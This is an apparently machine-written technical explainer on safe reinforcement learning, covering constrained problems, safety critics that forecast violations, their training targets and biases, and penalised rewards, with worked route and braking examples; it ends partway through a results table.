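# Reward shaping with safety critics: combining task reward and a learned cost estimate into one training signal

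## Task reward, safety cost and the safety critic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward scores the result. Training adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. A reward that measures only progress at a task can favour dangerous behaviour. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns high reward for speed and so runs a greater risk of collision. One remedy is to train a second network, the safety critic, to predict future harm, and to lower the agent's reward wherever the predicted harm is high. Altering a reward to guide learning is called reward shaping.

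### States, actions, rewards and values

At each step, a delivery robot crossing a warehouse is in some state, which covers its position, its speed and the position of everything around it. The robot chooses an action, such as turning left or braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The policy is the rule that picks the action. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy picks at random according to set probabilities. An episode is one run from start to finish.

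The agent tries to maximize its return, the total reward over an episode, so accepting a low reward now can be worthwhile if it leads to higher ones later. Most methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on these concepts, gives two reasons for discounting: a gain now is worth more than the same gain later, and the sum stays finite even when the episode never ends.

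A value function gives the return to expect from a certain point onward. Write $s$ for a state, $a$ for an action, $r(s,a)$ for the task reward and $\pi$ for the policy. The value of a state, and the value of an action in a state, are then

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right].$$

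The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the chance involved, both in the policy and in the environment. Value functions obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy takes there. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Suppose the robot earns 10 on reaching the right shelf and nothing before, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The final action is worth 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. A learning algorithm can apply the rule over and over to single recorded steps, and the effect of a reward at the end spreads backwards to the choices that led there. In modern systems a neural network learns $V$ or $Q$, and researchers call such a network a critic.

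### Cost, budget and the constrained problem

A non-negative cost $c$, separate from the task reward, marks a safety violation at a step. For example, it might be 1 when the robot hits a shelf and 0 otherwise. Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, assigns a cost for touching hazards, displacing them, leaving safe regions and exceeding speed limits (*SB-TRPO*, 2025).

The budget $d$ is the largest total cost per episode that the designer will accept on average. If each collision costs 1, a budget of 0.05 permits one collision in twenty episodes. Reward, cost and budget together define the constrained problem, or in full a constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) With $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for the same sum taken over costs, the problem is

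$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d.$$

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) state the constrained problem for any number of costs, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if it respects every limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. *SGPC* (2026), a method for training safe policies, starts from the same problem with a single limit $d$.

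Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the constrained problem "deliberately different from reward shaping", because it measures reward and cost separately and never adds them. This separation is practical because a designer can often say how many collisions per thousand trips are tolerable. Combining reward and cost would require the designer to decide how many deliveries one collision is worth, which few people can readily do.

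The formal sum usually discounts costs as well as rewards, which affects what a budget permits. At a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 100 uses up only 0.37 of a unit of the budget. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) therefore give cost its own discount factor, $\gamma_c$, in *ProSh*, a method for keeping expected cost within a budget. They observe that practitioners often set it higher than the reward discount factor because meeting the constraint takes priority. But when the two factors differ, the best policy may have to depend on earlier steps as well as on the current state.

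### Why raw cost is a weak training signal

The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract the cost from the reward whenever one occurs. However, the cost is sparse. It is 0 at most steps of most episodes, and it does not distinguish a careful manoeuvre from a near miss. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, leave the raw cost out of the reward because its value at any one moment means little.

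Cost also arrives too late. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, describe a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. They call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet a violation but every course of action from it leads to one. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead, the car hits them about 1.4 seconds later even under full braking. An agent that makes ten decisions a second passes through about thirteen steps of zero cost before the collision, and no action in those steps can prevent it because the agent had already chosen too high a speed.

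A safety critic fills the gap by applying the idea of a value function to cost:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right].$$

Some methods train the critic to predict this sum, while others train it to predict the chance of a future violation. In the car example, with $\gamma_c = 0.95$ and a collision fourteen steps ahead, an accurate critic outputs about $0.95^{14} = 0.49$, while the raw cost is still 0. The output rises towards 1 as the collision gets closer. It is already above zero in earlier states where the current policy tends to drive too fast, which is more useful because the agent can still slow down there.

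An ordinary agent that receives the raw penalty also forecasts it, because the Bellman equation carries the penalty back to earlier states in the agent's value function. A separate critic makes the forecast independent of the task, so it can have its own discount factor and remain in use when the task changes. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train a safety critic on labels that mark each state only as safe or unsafe, in a setting where failures are tolerable, and then transfer it to a new task where they are not. Another advantage, according to Mhamed and Gu, is that the critic can start out pessimistic, treating every state as unsafe until experience indicates otherwise.

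The critic still learns from the same sparse labels, and it can fail when there are too few of them. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings in which a monitor stops each unsafe run at its first violation. Each unsafe run therefore has only one label, at its last step, and nothing marks which earlier action caused the violation. In their simulated highway, a critic trained on those labels estimated a cost near zero even when the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles.

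Their remedy spreads the single label over the whole run. A sequence model predicts the run's total cost from its opening steps, and each step is assigned the change in that prediction. A correction at the end makes these amounts add up to the original label. Because the totals match, the set of feasible policies and the best policy among them stay the same. Violation rates fell roughly fivefold across the highway task and a robot-arm task, with no statistically significant loss of task reward. The method learns only correlations, so it finds risky situations, which may differ from the actions that cause harm. *TraCeS* (2025) learns how much each step contributes to a violation from similar labels on whole runs, but it needs someone to label new runs during training.

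None of these techniques helps when the training data contain no violations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a minimal example with one decision, two actions and a cost budget of 0. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. If the training data never included the unsafe event, the learned cost model predicts 0 for both actions and the agent picks the unsafe one. When real violations follow, the algorithm raises the weight on predicted cost, but the agent's choice stays the same because the predicted cost of both actions is still 0.

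### The route example

In a simple example of the constrained problem, an agent chooses between two routes once per episode. The shortcut gives a task reward of 10 but has a 10% chance of causing a violation, which has a cost of 1. The detour gives a reward of 6 with no risk of a violation. The budget is 0.05 expected violations per episode.

Let $p$ be the probability of taking the shortcut. The expected task reward is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$, and the expected cost is $0.1p$. Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy uses the whole cost budget of 0.05. Setting $0.1p = 0.05$ gives $p = 0.5$ and an expected reward of 8.

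| Policy | Expected task reward | Expected violations | Within the budget of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortcut | 10 | 0.10 | No |
| Shortcut half the time | 8 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Always the detour | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Without randomness, only the top and bottom rows are available, and the best feasible choice earns 6. Randomness helps here because of the budget. A problem without constraints always has an optimal deterministic policy, as OpenAI's tutorial notes, but a problem with a cost limit may not. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) takes this point about cost limits from the mathematician Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. The amount of randomness can be small. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that the best policy for a remote-estimation problem mixes at most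 two deterministic policies, as the route policy does.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an example with the same structure and a budget of 0.5, in which the best policy takes each of two actions half the time. A safety mechanism that forbids the costly action would rule out that policy.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues that random policies can behave badly in practice, giving the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. However, deterministic policies are harder to optimize. When the environment is known, linear programming finds the best random policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known exact method stays fast as problems grow. McMahan gives an efficient algorithm that finds a policy as close to the best deterministic one as desired.

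Adding information to the state sometimes removes the need for a randomized policy. Mhamed and Gu consider a ten-step episode with a cost budget of 5, in which the best plan is to stay in a costly state for exactly five steps. An agent that observes only its present state has to choose at random when to leave. If its state also includes the cost so far, a deterministic rule is enough. Tracking the cost does not help in the route example, where the agent makes its only choice before incurring any cost.

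The answer of 8 also assumes that the budget limits the average cost per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, the mixed policy takes the shortcut about 500 times and causes about 50 violations, each twenty times the budget. A stricter rule, which McMahan also discusses, requires every possible episode to stay within the budget. This rules out the shortcut, and the best policy then earns 6.

### Uses of the critic, and three quantities in tension

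A safety critic can act on the reward, the policy updates or the actions. Honari and colleagues use it in the reward, rescaling the task reward at each step according to the predicted risk. A critic can also constrain policy updates, much as Achiam and colleagues use estimates of future cost to keep each update close to the cost budget. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) penalises the policy during its update when predicted cost passes a tolerated level. Finally, a critic can filter actions before they take effect. Srinivasan and colleagues rule out actions whose predicted risk is too high, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) changes the proposed action as little as possible. Only the first use is reward shaping, since the other two can leave the task reward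 unchanged.

All three uses have to trade off task performance, violations during training and violations afterwards. Performance and safety conflict in the route example, where each reduction in risk also reduces reward. Violations during training are a separate concern because a policy that ends up safe may have done a great deal of damage while learning. Srinivasan and colleagues want the safety limit to hold throughout training as well as at the end. Bista repeats a recommendation from the makers of Safety Gym, an earlier set of test tasks, to report final task performance, final constraint satisfaction and the violations accumulated during learning.

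Reducing one kind of violation can also increase the other, since a critic needs examples of failure. Thomas and colleagues observe that agents that learn without a model of their environment typically have to commit some violations before they can avoid them. On the route, an agent that tries the shortcut 100 times commits about 10 violations and can estimate the 10% risk to within roughly 3 percentage points either way (one standard error). To narrow that to 1 point, it needs about 900 trials and 90 violations. Prior knowledge of the environment would let the agent avoid some of these violations. Rao and Jayanth (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, say the usual choice is between methods that need such knowledge and give strict guarantees, and methods that learn safety along with the task but respect the limit only on average. They propose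 a single value function for both goals and report near-zero violations in simulated control tasks after training.

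## Training the safety critic

A safety critic learns partly from its own predictions. The agent stores each step in a replay buffer. For each stored step, the training algorithm computes a target from the cost at that step and the critic's prediction for the next state, then moves the critic's output towards that target. The prediction usually comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, called the target network, so that the target changes slowly. Published methods use different formulas for the target, and the formula determines what the critic learns to predict.

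### What the critic predicts

Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic to predict a discounted chance of failure. Let $h$ be 1 if a violation occurs at the current step and 0 otherwise, and let a bar mark the target network. The target in their method, SQRL, is

$$y = h + (1-h)\,\gamma_c\,\bar Q(s',a').$$

The factor $(1-h)$ stops the calculation at the first violation. If that violation is certain to occur $k$ steps ahead, the value is $\gamma_c^k$. Training minimises the squared difference between the critic's output and $y$. Honari and colleagues reuse this critic in their method, SORL. Both methods end the episode at the first violation.

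In many tasks the episode continues after a violation. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, apply the same rule to such tasks in a method called RADPO:

$$y = h + (1-h)(1-e)\,\gamma_c\,\bar V(s'),$$

where $e$ is 1 if the episode ends at this step. They prove that the exact solution is the average of $\gamma_c^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps until the first violation and a run without violations contributes 0. This is the same quantity as in SQRL, but the RADPO critic takes only the state as input and has a different loss, the binary cross-entropy $-y\log V-(1-y)\log(1-V)$. Both losses are lowest when the output equals the average target. Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes more heavily: an output of 0.01 where the target is 1 costs 4.6, against 0.98 under squared error.

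Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, train the critic of their method, SMPO, on the expected discounted total cost:

$$y = c + \gamma_c \sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a').$$

This target has no cut-off, so every later violation adds to it in proportion to its cost. The sum averages over the actions the current policy might take. Ordinary Q-learning would instead use the action with the highest value, which makes no sense for cost because the agent does not try to maximise it.

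The critic of Mhamed and Gu, in SCPO, predicts the chance that the whole episode stays within the budget. Let $f$ be 1 while the total cost so far is within the budget and 0 afterwards. The simplest target is $y = f(s)\,\bar V(s')$, and the state must include the cost so far. An early passage of the paper describes the output as the chance of an unsafe run, but the formal definition makes it high when the agent is safe. Subtracting it from 1 gives a risk $R$ that is comparable with the other critics:

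$$y_R = (1-f(s)) + f(s)\,\bar R(s').$$

This is SQRL's rule with a discount factor of 1 and with "budget exceeded" in place of "violation".

An example run has eight steps, numbered 0 to 7, with violations at steps 2 and 5 that cost 1 each. $\gamma_c$ is 0.9 and the budget is 1. The table gives the correct value at step 0 for this run and three variations, assuming the agent is certain to follow each one.

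| Run | Chance of failure (SQRL, SORL) | Time to first violation (RADPO) | Total cost (SMPO) | Chance of exceeding the budget (SCPO, converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations at steps 2 and 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Only the violation at step 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Second violation costs 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.58 | 1 |
| Violations at steps 4 and 7 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 1 |

The SQRL and RADPO values depend only on when the first violation occurs, not on repetition or severity. However, the RADPO value rises again after each violation, so a penalty applied at every step still reflects repeated violations. At step 3 of the first run, for example, the value is 0.81 because the next violation is two steps away. The SMPO total depends on timing, repetition and severity, but it combines them into one number, so a mild violation soon and a severe one later can give the same total.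 The SCPO value does not depend on timing, and severity affects it only where it pushes the total over the budget. Mhamed and Gu also offer a discounted estimate of their value, which reflects how soon the budget runs out. For the first run, it gives a converted risk of $0.9^5$, or 0.59.

Simsir and colleagues tested the choice of target by replacing their critic with an ordinary discounted-cost critic in three simulated tasks. In a task where a car-like robot drives to goals among hazards, the ordinary critic led to less reward and more violations. In a circling task, the two versions earned similar rewards, but RADPO had fewer violations late in training. In a running task with a speed limit, RADPO had the lowest cost of the variants tested but gave up some reward. They argue that predicting the first violation helps most when the agent can detect a hazard in advance and steer around it.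 When unsafe behaviour lasts for many steps, as speeding does, the total cost is already a strong signal.

### Choosing the discount factor

The discount factor $\gamma_c$ determines how far ahead of a violation the critic's estimate starts to rise. A violation that is certain to occur in 10 steps has a value of 0.90 at $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and 0.35 at $\gamma_c = 0.9$. At 50 steps, the values are 0.61 and 0.005. Zhang and Guo use 0.99, while Simsir and colleagues use 0.9 for the critic and 0.99 for the task reward.

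Simsir and colleagues interpret the critic's value using an imaginary clock that stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma_c$. The value is the probability that the first violation happens before the clock stops, which takes about 10 steps on average when $\gamma_c = 0.9$ and about 100 when $\gamma_c = 0.99$. They warn against reading it as the plain probability of a violation. At $\gamma_c = 0.9$, for example, a value of 0.35 can mean a certain violation 10 steps away or a 35% chance of an immediate one.

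The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. In the earlier braking example, the collision becomes unavoidable fourteen steps before it happens. At that point, the value is 0.87 with $\gamma_c = 0.99$ but 0.23 with $\gamma_c = 0.9$. In tests by Simsir and colleagues, higher values of $\gamma_c$ made the policy more cautious, especially in the running task.

A high $\gamma_c$ makes neighbouring situations harder to tell apart. The values of violations 10 and 11 steps away differ by 0.035 at $\gamma_c = 0.9$ but by only 0.009 at 0.99. A high $\gamma_c$ also carries errors further back. If every target is too high by 0.01, the critic's error can build up to $0.01/(1-\gamma_c)$, which is 0.1 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.99. At $\gamma_c = 1$, the equation no longer has a single solution. In a run that never ended, a critic that predicted certain failure everywhere would satisfy SCPO's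 rule. SCPO avoids this because its episodes end, and the last target is whether the run stayed within the budget.

Discounting also causes problems when the budget covers undiscounted cost. SMPO adds the cost so far to the critic's forecast and compares the sum with a budget of 25 for a 1,000-step episode. An agent that incurs an average cost of 0.05 per step will finish at 50, twice the budget. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, however, the correct forecast at the start is only about 5. The sum doesn't reach 25 until about step 400, when the agent has already incurred a cost of 20.

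### Rare violations and old data

If one step in 1,000 is a violation, a random batch of 256 stored steps contains no violation about 77% of the time. Most updates therefore train the critic only on steps without violations. Violations also become rarer as the policy improves.

Honari and colleagues keep a second buffer that holds only unsafe steps, and train the critic on both buffers together. This can bias the critic, because each unsafe step goes into both buffers and counts twice if training draws evenly from the combined data. In the route example, the shortcut causes a violation 10% of the time, so 100 trips would supply 90 safe records and 20 unsafe ones, and the critic would learn a risk of 18%. The bias disappears if the state and action fully determine whether a violation follows, since the extra copies then carry the same label as every other record of that situation.

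Old data cause a different error. The replay buffer holds steps from every policy the agent has had, including the nearly random one it started with. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a cautious action can look dangerous in such data because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the critic on fresh runs with their action filter switched on, which requires new data at every round. The critic then estimates the risk of the filtered policy, so it would underestimate the risk if the agent later acted without the filter.

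Zhang and Guo avoid old data by emptying the buffer at the start of each training epoch of 30,000 steps. This keeps the critic's training data recent but discards the record of rare violations. Simsir and colleagues keep up to a million steps and accept that their critic then predicts the risk of a mixture of past policies. For example, if visits to a state led to a violation 40% of the time under an early policy and 2% of the time under the current one, a buffer with equal numbers of visits from each gives a target of about 21%.

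This problem affects a critic less if it also takes the action as input. The immediate outcome of an action in a given state does not depend on which policy chose it, and the algorithm can sample the next action in the target from the current policy. RADPO's critic takes only the state, so its predictions still reflect the choices of old policies.

### Estimates that are too low or too high

An agent that prefers low predicted risk systematically chooses actions whose risk the critic underestimates, even if the critic's errors average out to zero. Suppose ten actions all have a true risk of 0.30 and the critic's independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 on average, and the agent tends to pick the action with that estimate.

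A critic's cost estimate can move far from the true cost during training. Simsir and colleagues found that the cost critic of one of their comparison methods fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. Training kept pushing the policy toward lower predicted cost, and the prediction had no lower limit. The return collapsed, and they had to add a floor at zero. Their own critic can output only values between 0 and 1, and the last layer of Zhang and Guo's critic cannot output a negative number.

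Honari and colleagues train two critics and use the larger estimate. If both have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the larger estimate is too high by about 0.056 on average. This offsets some of the underestimation, but it also makes harmless actions look slightly risky. Simsir and colleagues instead average eight critics, which would cut independent errors by a factor of about 2.8 without pushing the estimate up or down. However, this requires eight networks, and averaging doesn't remove the mistakes that critics trained on the same data tend to share.

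Zhang and Guo worry about the opposite error, because a critic that exaggerates future cost stops the agent from exploring. They add a penalty on the size of the critic's output, so that the loss becomes

$$(Q-y)^2 + \lambda_Q Q^2,\qquad \lambda_Q = 0.1.$$

For a fixed target, the best output is $y/1.1$, about 9% too low. The shrinkage compounds, since each target contains a prediction that has already shrunk. If the network could fit every state and action freely, the result would be

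$$Q = \frac{c + 0.99\,Q'}{1.1} = \frac{c}{1.1} + 0.9\,Q'.$$

The penalty would in effect lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. A violation 10 steps away would then have a value of 0.32 instead of 0.90. A real network will not follow this calculation exactly, but a small penalty may greatly reduce how far ahead the critic predicts violations.

Zhang and Guo tested the penalty by removing it in two navigation tasks, with three runs each. Without it, the agent earned less reward for much of training, though it ended at a similar level. Costs settled more slowly in one task, and both reward and cost varied more in the other. Zhang and Guo also limit the forecast to between 0 and the budget before using it to scale the reward. This prevents extreme values, but all forecasts above the budget then scale the reward by the same amount.

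### Overestimating on purpose

When a violation is catastrophic, a critic that is too pessimistic may be the better choice. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, build the overestimate into the loss:

$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q-y)^2\right].$$

Here $D$ is the replay buffer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Minimising the first term raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would take, while minimising the second lowers the predicted risk of actions in the recorded data. The two effects roughly cancel when the policy behaves as it did in the data. If the policy starts to favour actions missing from the data, the critic predicts a high risk for them until the agent has evidence about them. The idea comes from conservative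 Q-learning, which learns from fixed recordings and uses the opposite signs to underestimate the reward of untested actions.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the chance of failure after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

$$\chi + \zeta + B - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{where}\quad B = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The permitted failure rate is $\chi$, the sampling error is $\zeta$ and the average overestimate is $\Delta$. A larger overestimate lowers the bound. The term $B$ covers the change in the policy, where $\delta$ limits the size of an update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount by which the new policy's actions change the expected risk in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $B$ is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so it exceeds 1 once $\epsilon_C$ passes about 0.0007. The bound then gives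 no information unless the overestimate cancels $B$, since no probability can be above 1. The formula is more useful for showing that smaller updates and a more pessimistic critic both reduce the risk than for its numerical values.

In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods.

Deliberate overestimation makes the critic's risk estimates less detailed. If the critic gives a risk of 0.8 to every action in a state, the agent has no safety reason to prefer one over another. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car-like robot must reach a goal among 20 hazards. The paper compared the slope of the predicted cost, meaning how fast it changes from place to place, with the true slope. The squared error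 was 1.95 for a conservative critic and 0.58 for an ordinary one.

### Pessimism only where the critic is uncertain

Bethell and colleagues propose the Uncertain Safety Critic, which applies pessimism mainly where the critic has little evidence. For each stored step, they compute an uncertainty score

$$u = g^\top\left(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\right)^{-1} g.$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of the critic's output at that step with respect to its parameters. The $g_i$ are the gradients for the other steps in the batch, and $\delta I$ is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high when the critic's prediction for a step depends on the parameters in a way that few other predictions do, so little other data supports it. The weight on the pessimistic part of the loss is $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

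The pessimistic part compares the predicted cost of random actions with that of the recorded action. According to the paper's explanation, it should raise the predicted cost of the random actions. However, the printed formula has the opposite sign from the loss of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, and minimising it as written would lower that cost. Anyone implementing the method should check the sign against the published code.

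The algorithm also tries to reduce the critic's uncertainty. It picks the most uncertain steps in the batch and gives each a made-up cost target, which is an average of the costs of similar steps about which the critic is more confident, weighted towards the closest ones. For example, if one neighbour is at distance 1 with cost 0 and another is at distance 3 with cost 1, the target is 0.25. These averages can be wrong near the edge of a hazard, where cost changes abruptly, so the algorithm also penalises the critic for moving far from its previous predictions.

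In CarGoal2, this critic had a slope error of 0.10, 83% lower than the ordinary critic's. Bethell and colleagues then compared agents in six tasks with five training runs each, and tested the trained agents in ten further runs. The table below gives the average cost per episode for three agents. All three use their critic both to penalise costly behaviour in the policy update and to screen actions, so the results do not test reward shaping directly.

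| Task | Budget | Training: ordinary critic | Training: conservative | Training: uncertain | After training: ordinary critic | After training: conservative | After training: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 4.80 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 31.20 | 27.00 | 20.30 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 | 0.00 | 7.90 | 15.90 |
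| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 0.00 | 14.10 | 13.60 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 | 3.12 | 2.98 | 2.45 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 16.00 | 0.20 |

The clearest gain from the uncertain critic is in task performance. In CarButton2, where the robot must press the right button among 14 hazards, the agent with the uncertain critic earned an average reward of 7.69 during training, compared with 6.45 with the conservative critic and 2.48 with the ordinary one. After training, this agent completed every test run in the five tasks for which Bethell and colleagues report success rates. The agent with the ordinary critic incurred zero cost in the button tasks, but it completed only half the runs in CarButton1 and none in CarButton2.

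The safety gains are smaller than the headline 40% reduction in violations suggests. In the conference version of *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) illustrate that figure with CarButton1, where they compare their method with an agent that has no safety mechanism. Their method's cost in that task was 8% higher than the conservative critic's. Its average cost exceeded the budget in four of the six tasks during training, and in four after training. Test results also varied widely. In CarGoal2, the average cost was 20.30, with a standard deviation of about 25.

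In CarButton2, removing the refinement step left the reward almost unchanged but raised the training cost from 6.32 to 8.02, so the made-up targets seem to improve safety despite the risk of errors near hazards.

### Learning the cost from human labels

Training any of these critics requires a cost for every step, or at least a marker for violations. Some kinds of harm are hard to detect with a hand-written rule. A person may recognise an aggressive lane change on a recording without being able to define it by speeds and distances. One solution is to ask people to label recorded runs as safe or unsafe and learn the cost from their labels.

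*Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposes a method of this kind, RLSF. The evaluator labels a stretch of behaviour as a whole, and a classifier learns from these labels which individual states are unsafe. Each state takes the label of its stretch, which makes many labels wrong. If only one step in a 20-step stretch is unsafe, the other 19 are also labelled unsafe. These errors matter less when the same states appear in many stretches. A safe state that occurs in 90 safe stretches and 10 unsafe ones is labelled unsafe only 10% of the time, while an unsafe state always is. To save the evaluator's time, RLSF requests labels only for behaviour that differs from what the evaluator has already labelled.

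The *TraCeS* method, which divides a run's label among its steps, suits harms that build up over time, where no single state is unsafe. Both methods need new labels as the agent's policy changes, because a new policy reaches situations that the old labels do not cover.

The critic cannot correct errors in a learned cost. Suppose the cost model wrongly marks one harmless step in 1,000 as a violation. In a 1,000-step episode, this adds an average cost of 1, enough to use up the whole budget in a task like CarGoal1. Even if a total-cost critic with $\gamma_c = 0.99$ learned perfectly from the costs it received, its forecast would be about 0.1 too high in every state. Missed violations are worse, because the critic then learns that the behaviour leading to them is safe.

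## Subtracting predicted cost from the reward

Additive shaping subtracts a multiple of the cost from the task reward. The safety weight $\lambda$ sets that multiple, so at $\lambda = 40$ one violation cancels 40 points of task reward. A designer can subtract either the cost observed at each step or the critic's forecast of future cost. With the same $\lambda$, the forecast version can penalize a distant violation a hundred times as heavily as the observed-cost version, even though the formulas look almost the same.

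### From weighted sums to a penalised reward

The formula began as a weighted sum of two long-run quantities. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, study tasks in which certain error states end the episode. They define the risk $\rho$ as the probability of reaching one. In a chemical plant, for instance, the return might measure the yield, and they think it inappropriate for that number to include the cost of an explosion that could kill people. They estimate value and risk separately, and look for the policy with the highest value whose risk stays below a chosen limit. Their algorithm borrows an idea from portfolio theory and maximises

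$$\xi V^\pi(s) - \rho^\pi(s).$$

At $\xi = 0$, the algorithm considers only risk. It then raises $\xi$ in steps until the risk in some state exceeds the limit. Dividing the formula by $\xi$ gives $V - \rho/\xi$, so $1/\xi$ is the safety weight.

Geibel and Wysotzki tried this on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them error states, where 21% of moves go in the wrong direction. The policy with the lowest risk had an average value of 0.442, and the policy that ignored risk had 0.460. With a risk limit of 13%, the algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$, equivalent to a safety weight of about 1.6, and its policy lay between the two.

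If value and risk have the same discount factor, maximising the weighted sum gives the same optimal policies as subtracting $1/\xi$ from the reward whenever the agent enters an error state. If the discount factors differ, the sum no longer behaves like the value of a single reward, and Geibel and Wysotzki warn that learning may oscillate.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the penalty at every step:

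$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,c(s,a),\qquad \hat V^\pi(s) = V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda V_c^\pi(s).$$

The second equation follows from the first because summing the differences gives the same result as subtracting the sums. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore train on $\hat r$ with a single critic. This method, RCPO, also adjusts $\lambda$ during training.

In the route example, the shortcut has an expected penalised reward of $10 - 0.1\lambda$ and the detour has 6, so the agent switches to the detour once $\lambda$ exceeds 40.

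This calculation leaves out the budget $d$. Bista includes it in the full objective, $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$, but for a fixed $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is a constant and does not change which policy is best. The agent is penalised for every violation, including those the budget allows. Some methods penalise only the excess over the budget. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this kind, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight grows without limit. Large weights can make training noisy and the policy too cautious.

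### How fixed weights behave in practice

A weight that works in one task can fail in another. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%, using the torque at each step as the cost. The table gives torque and task reward for three fixed weights.

| Robot | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 |
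| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 |
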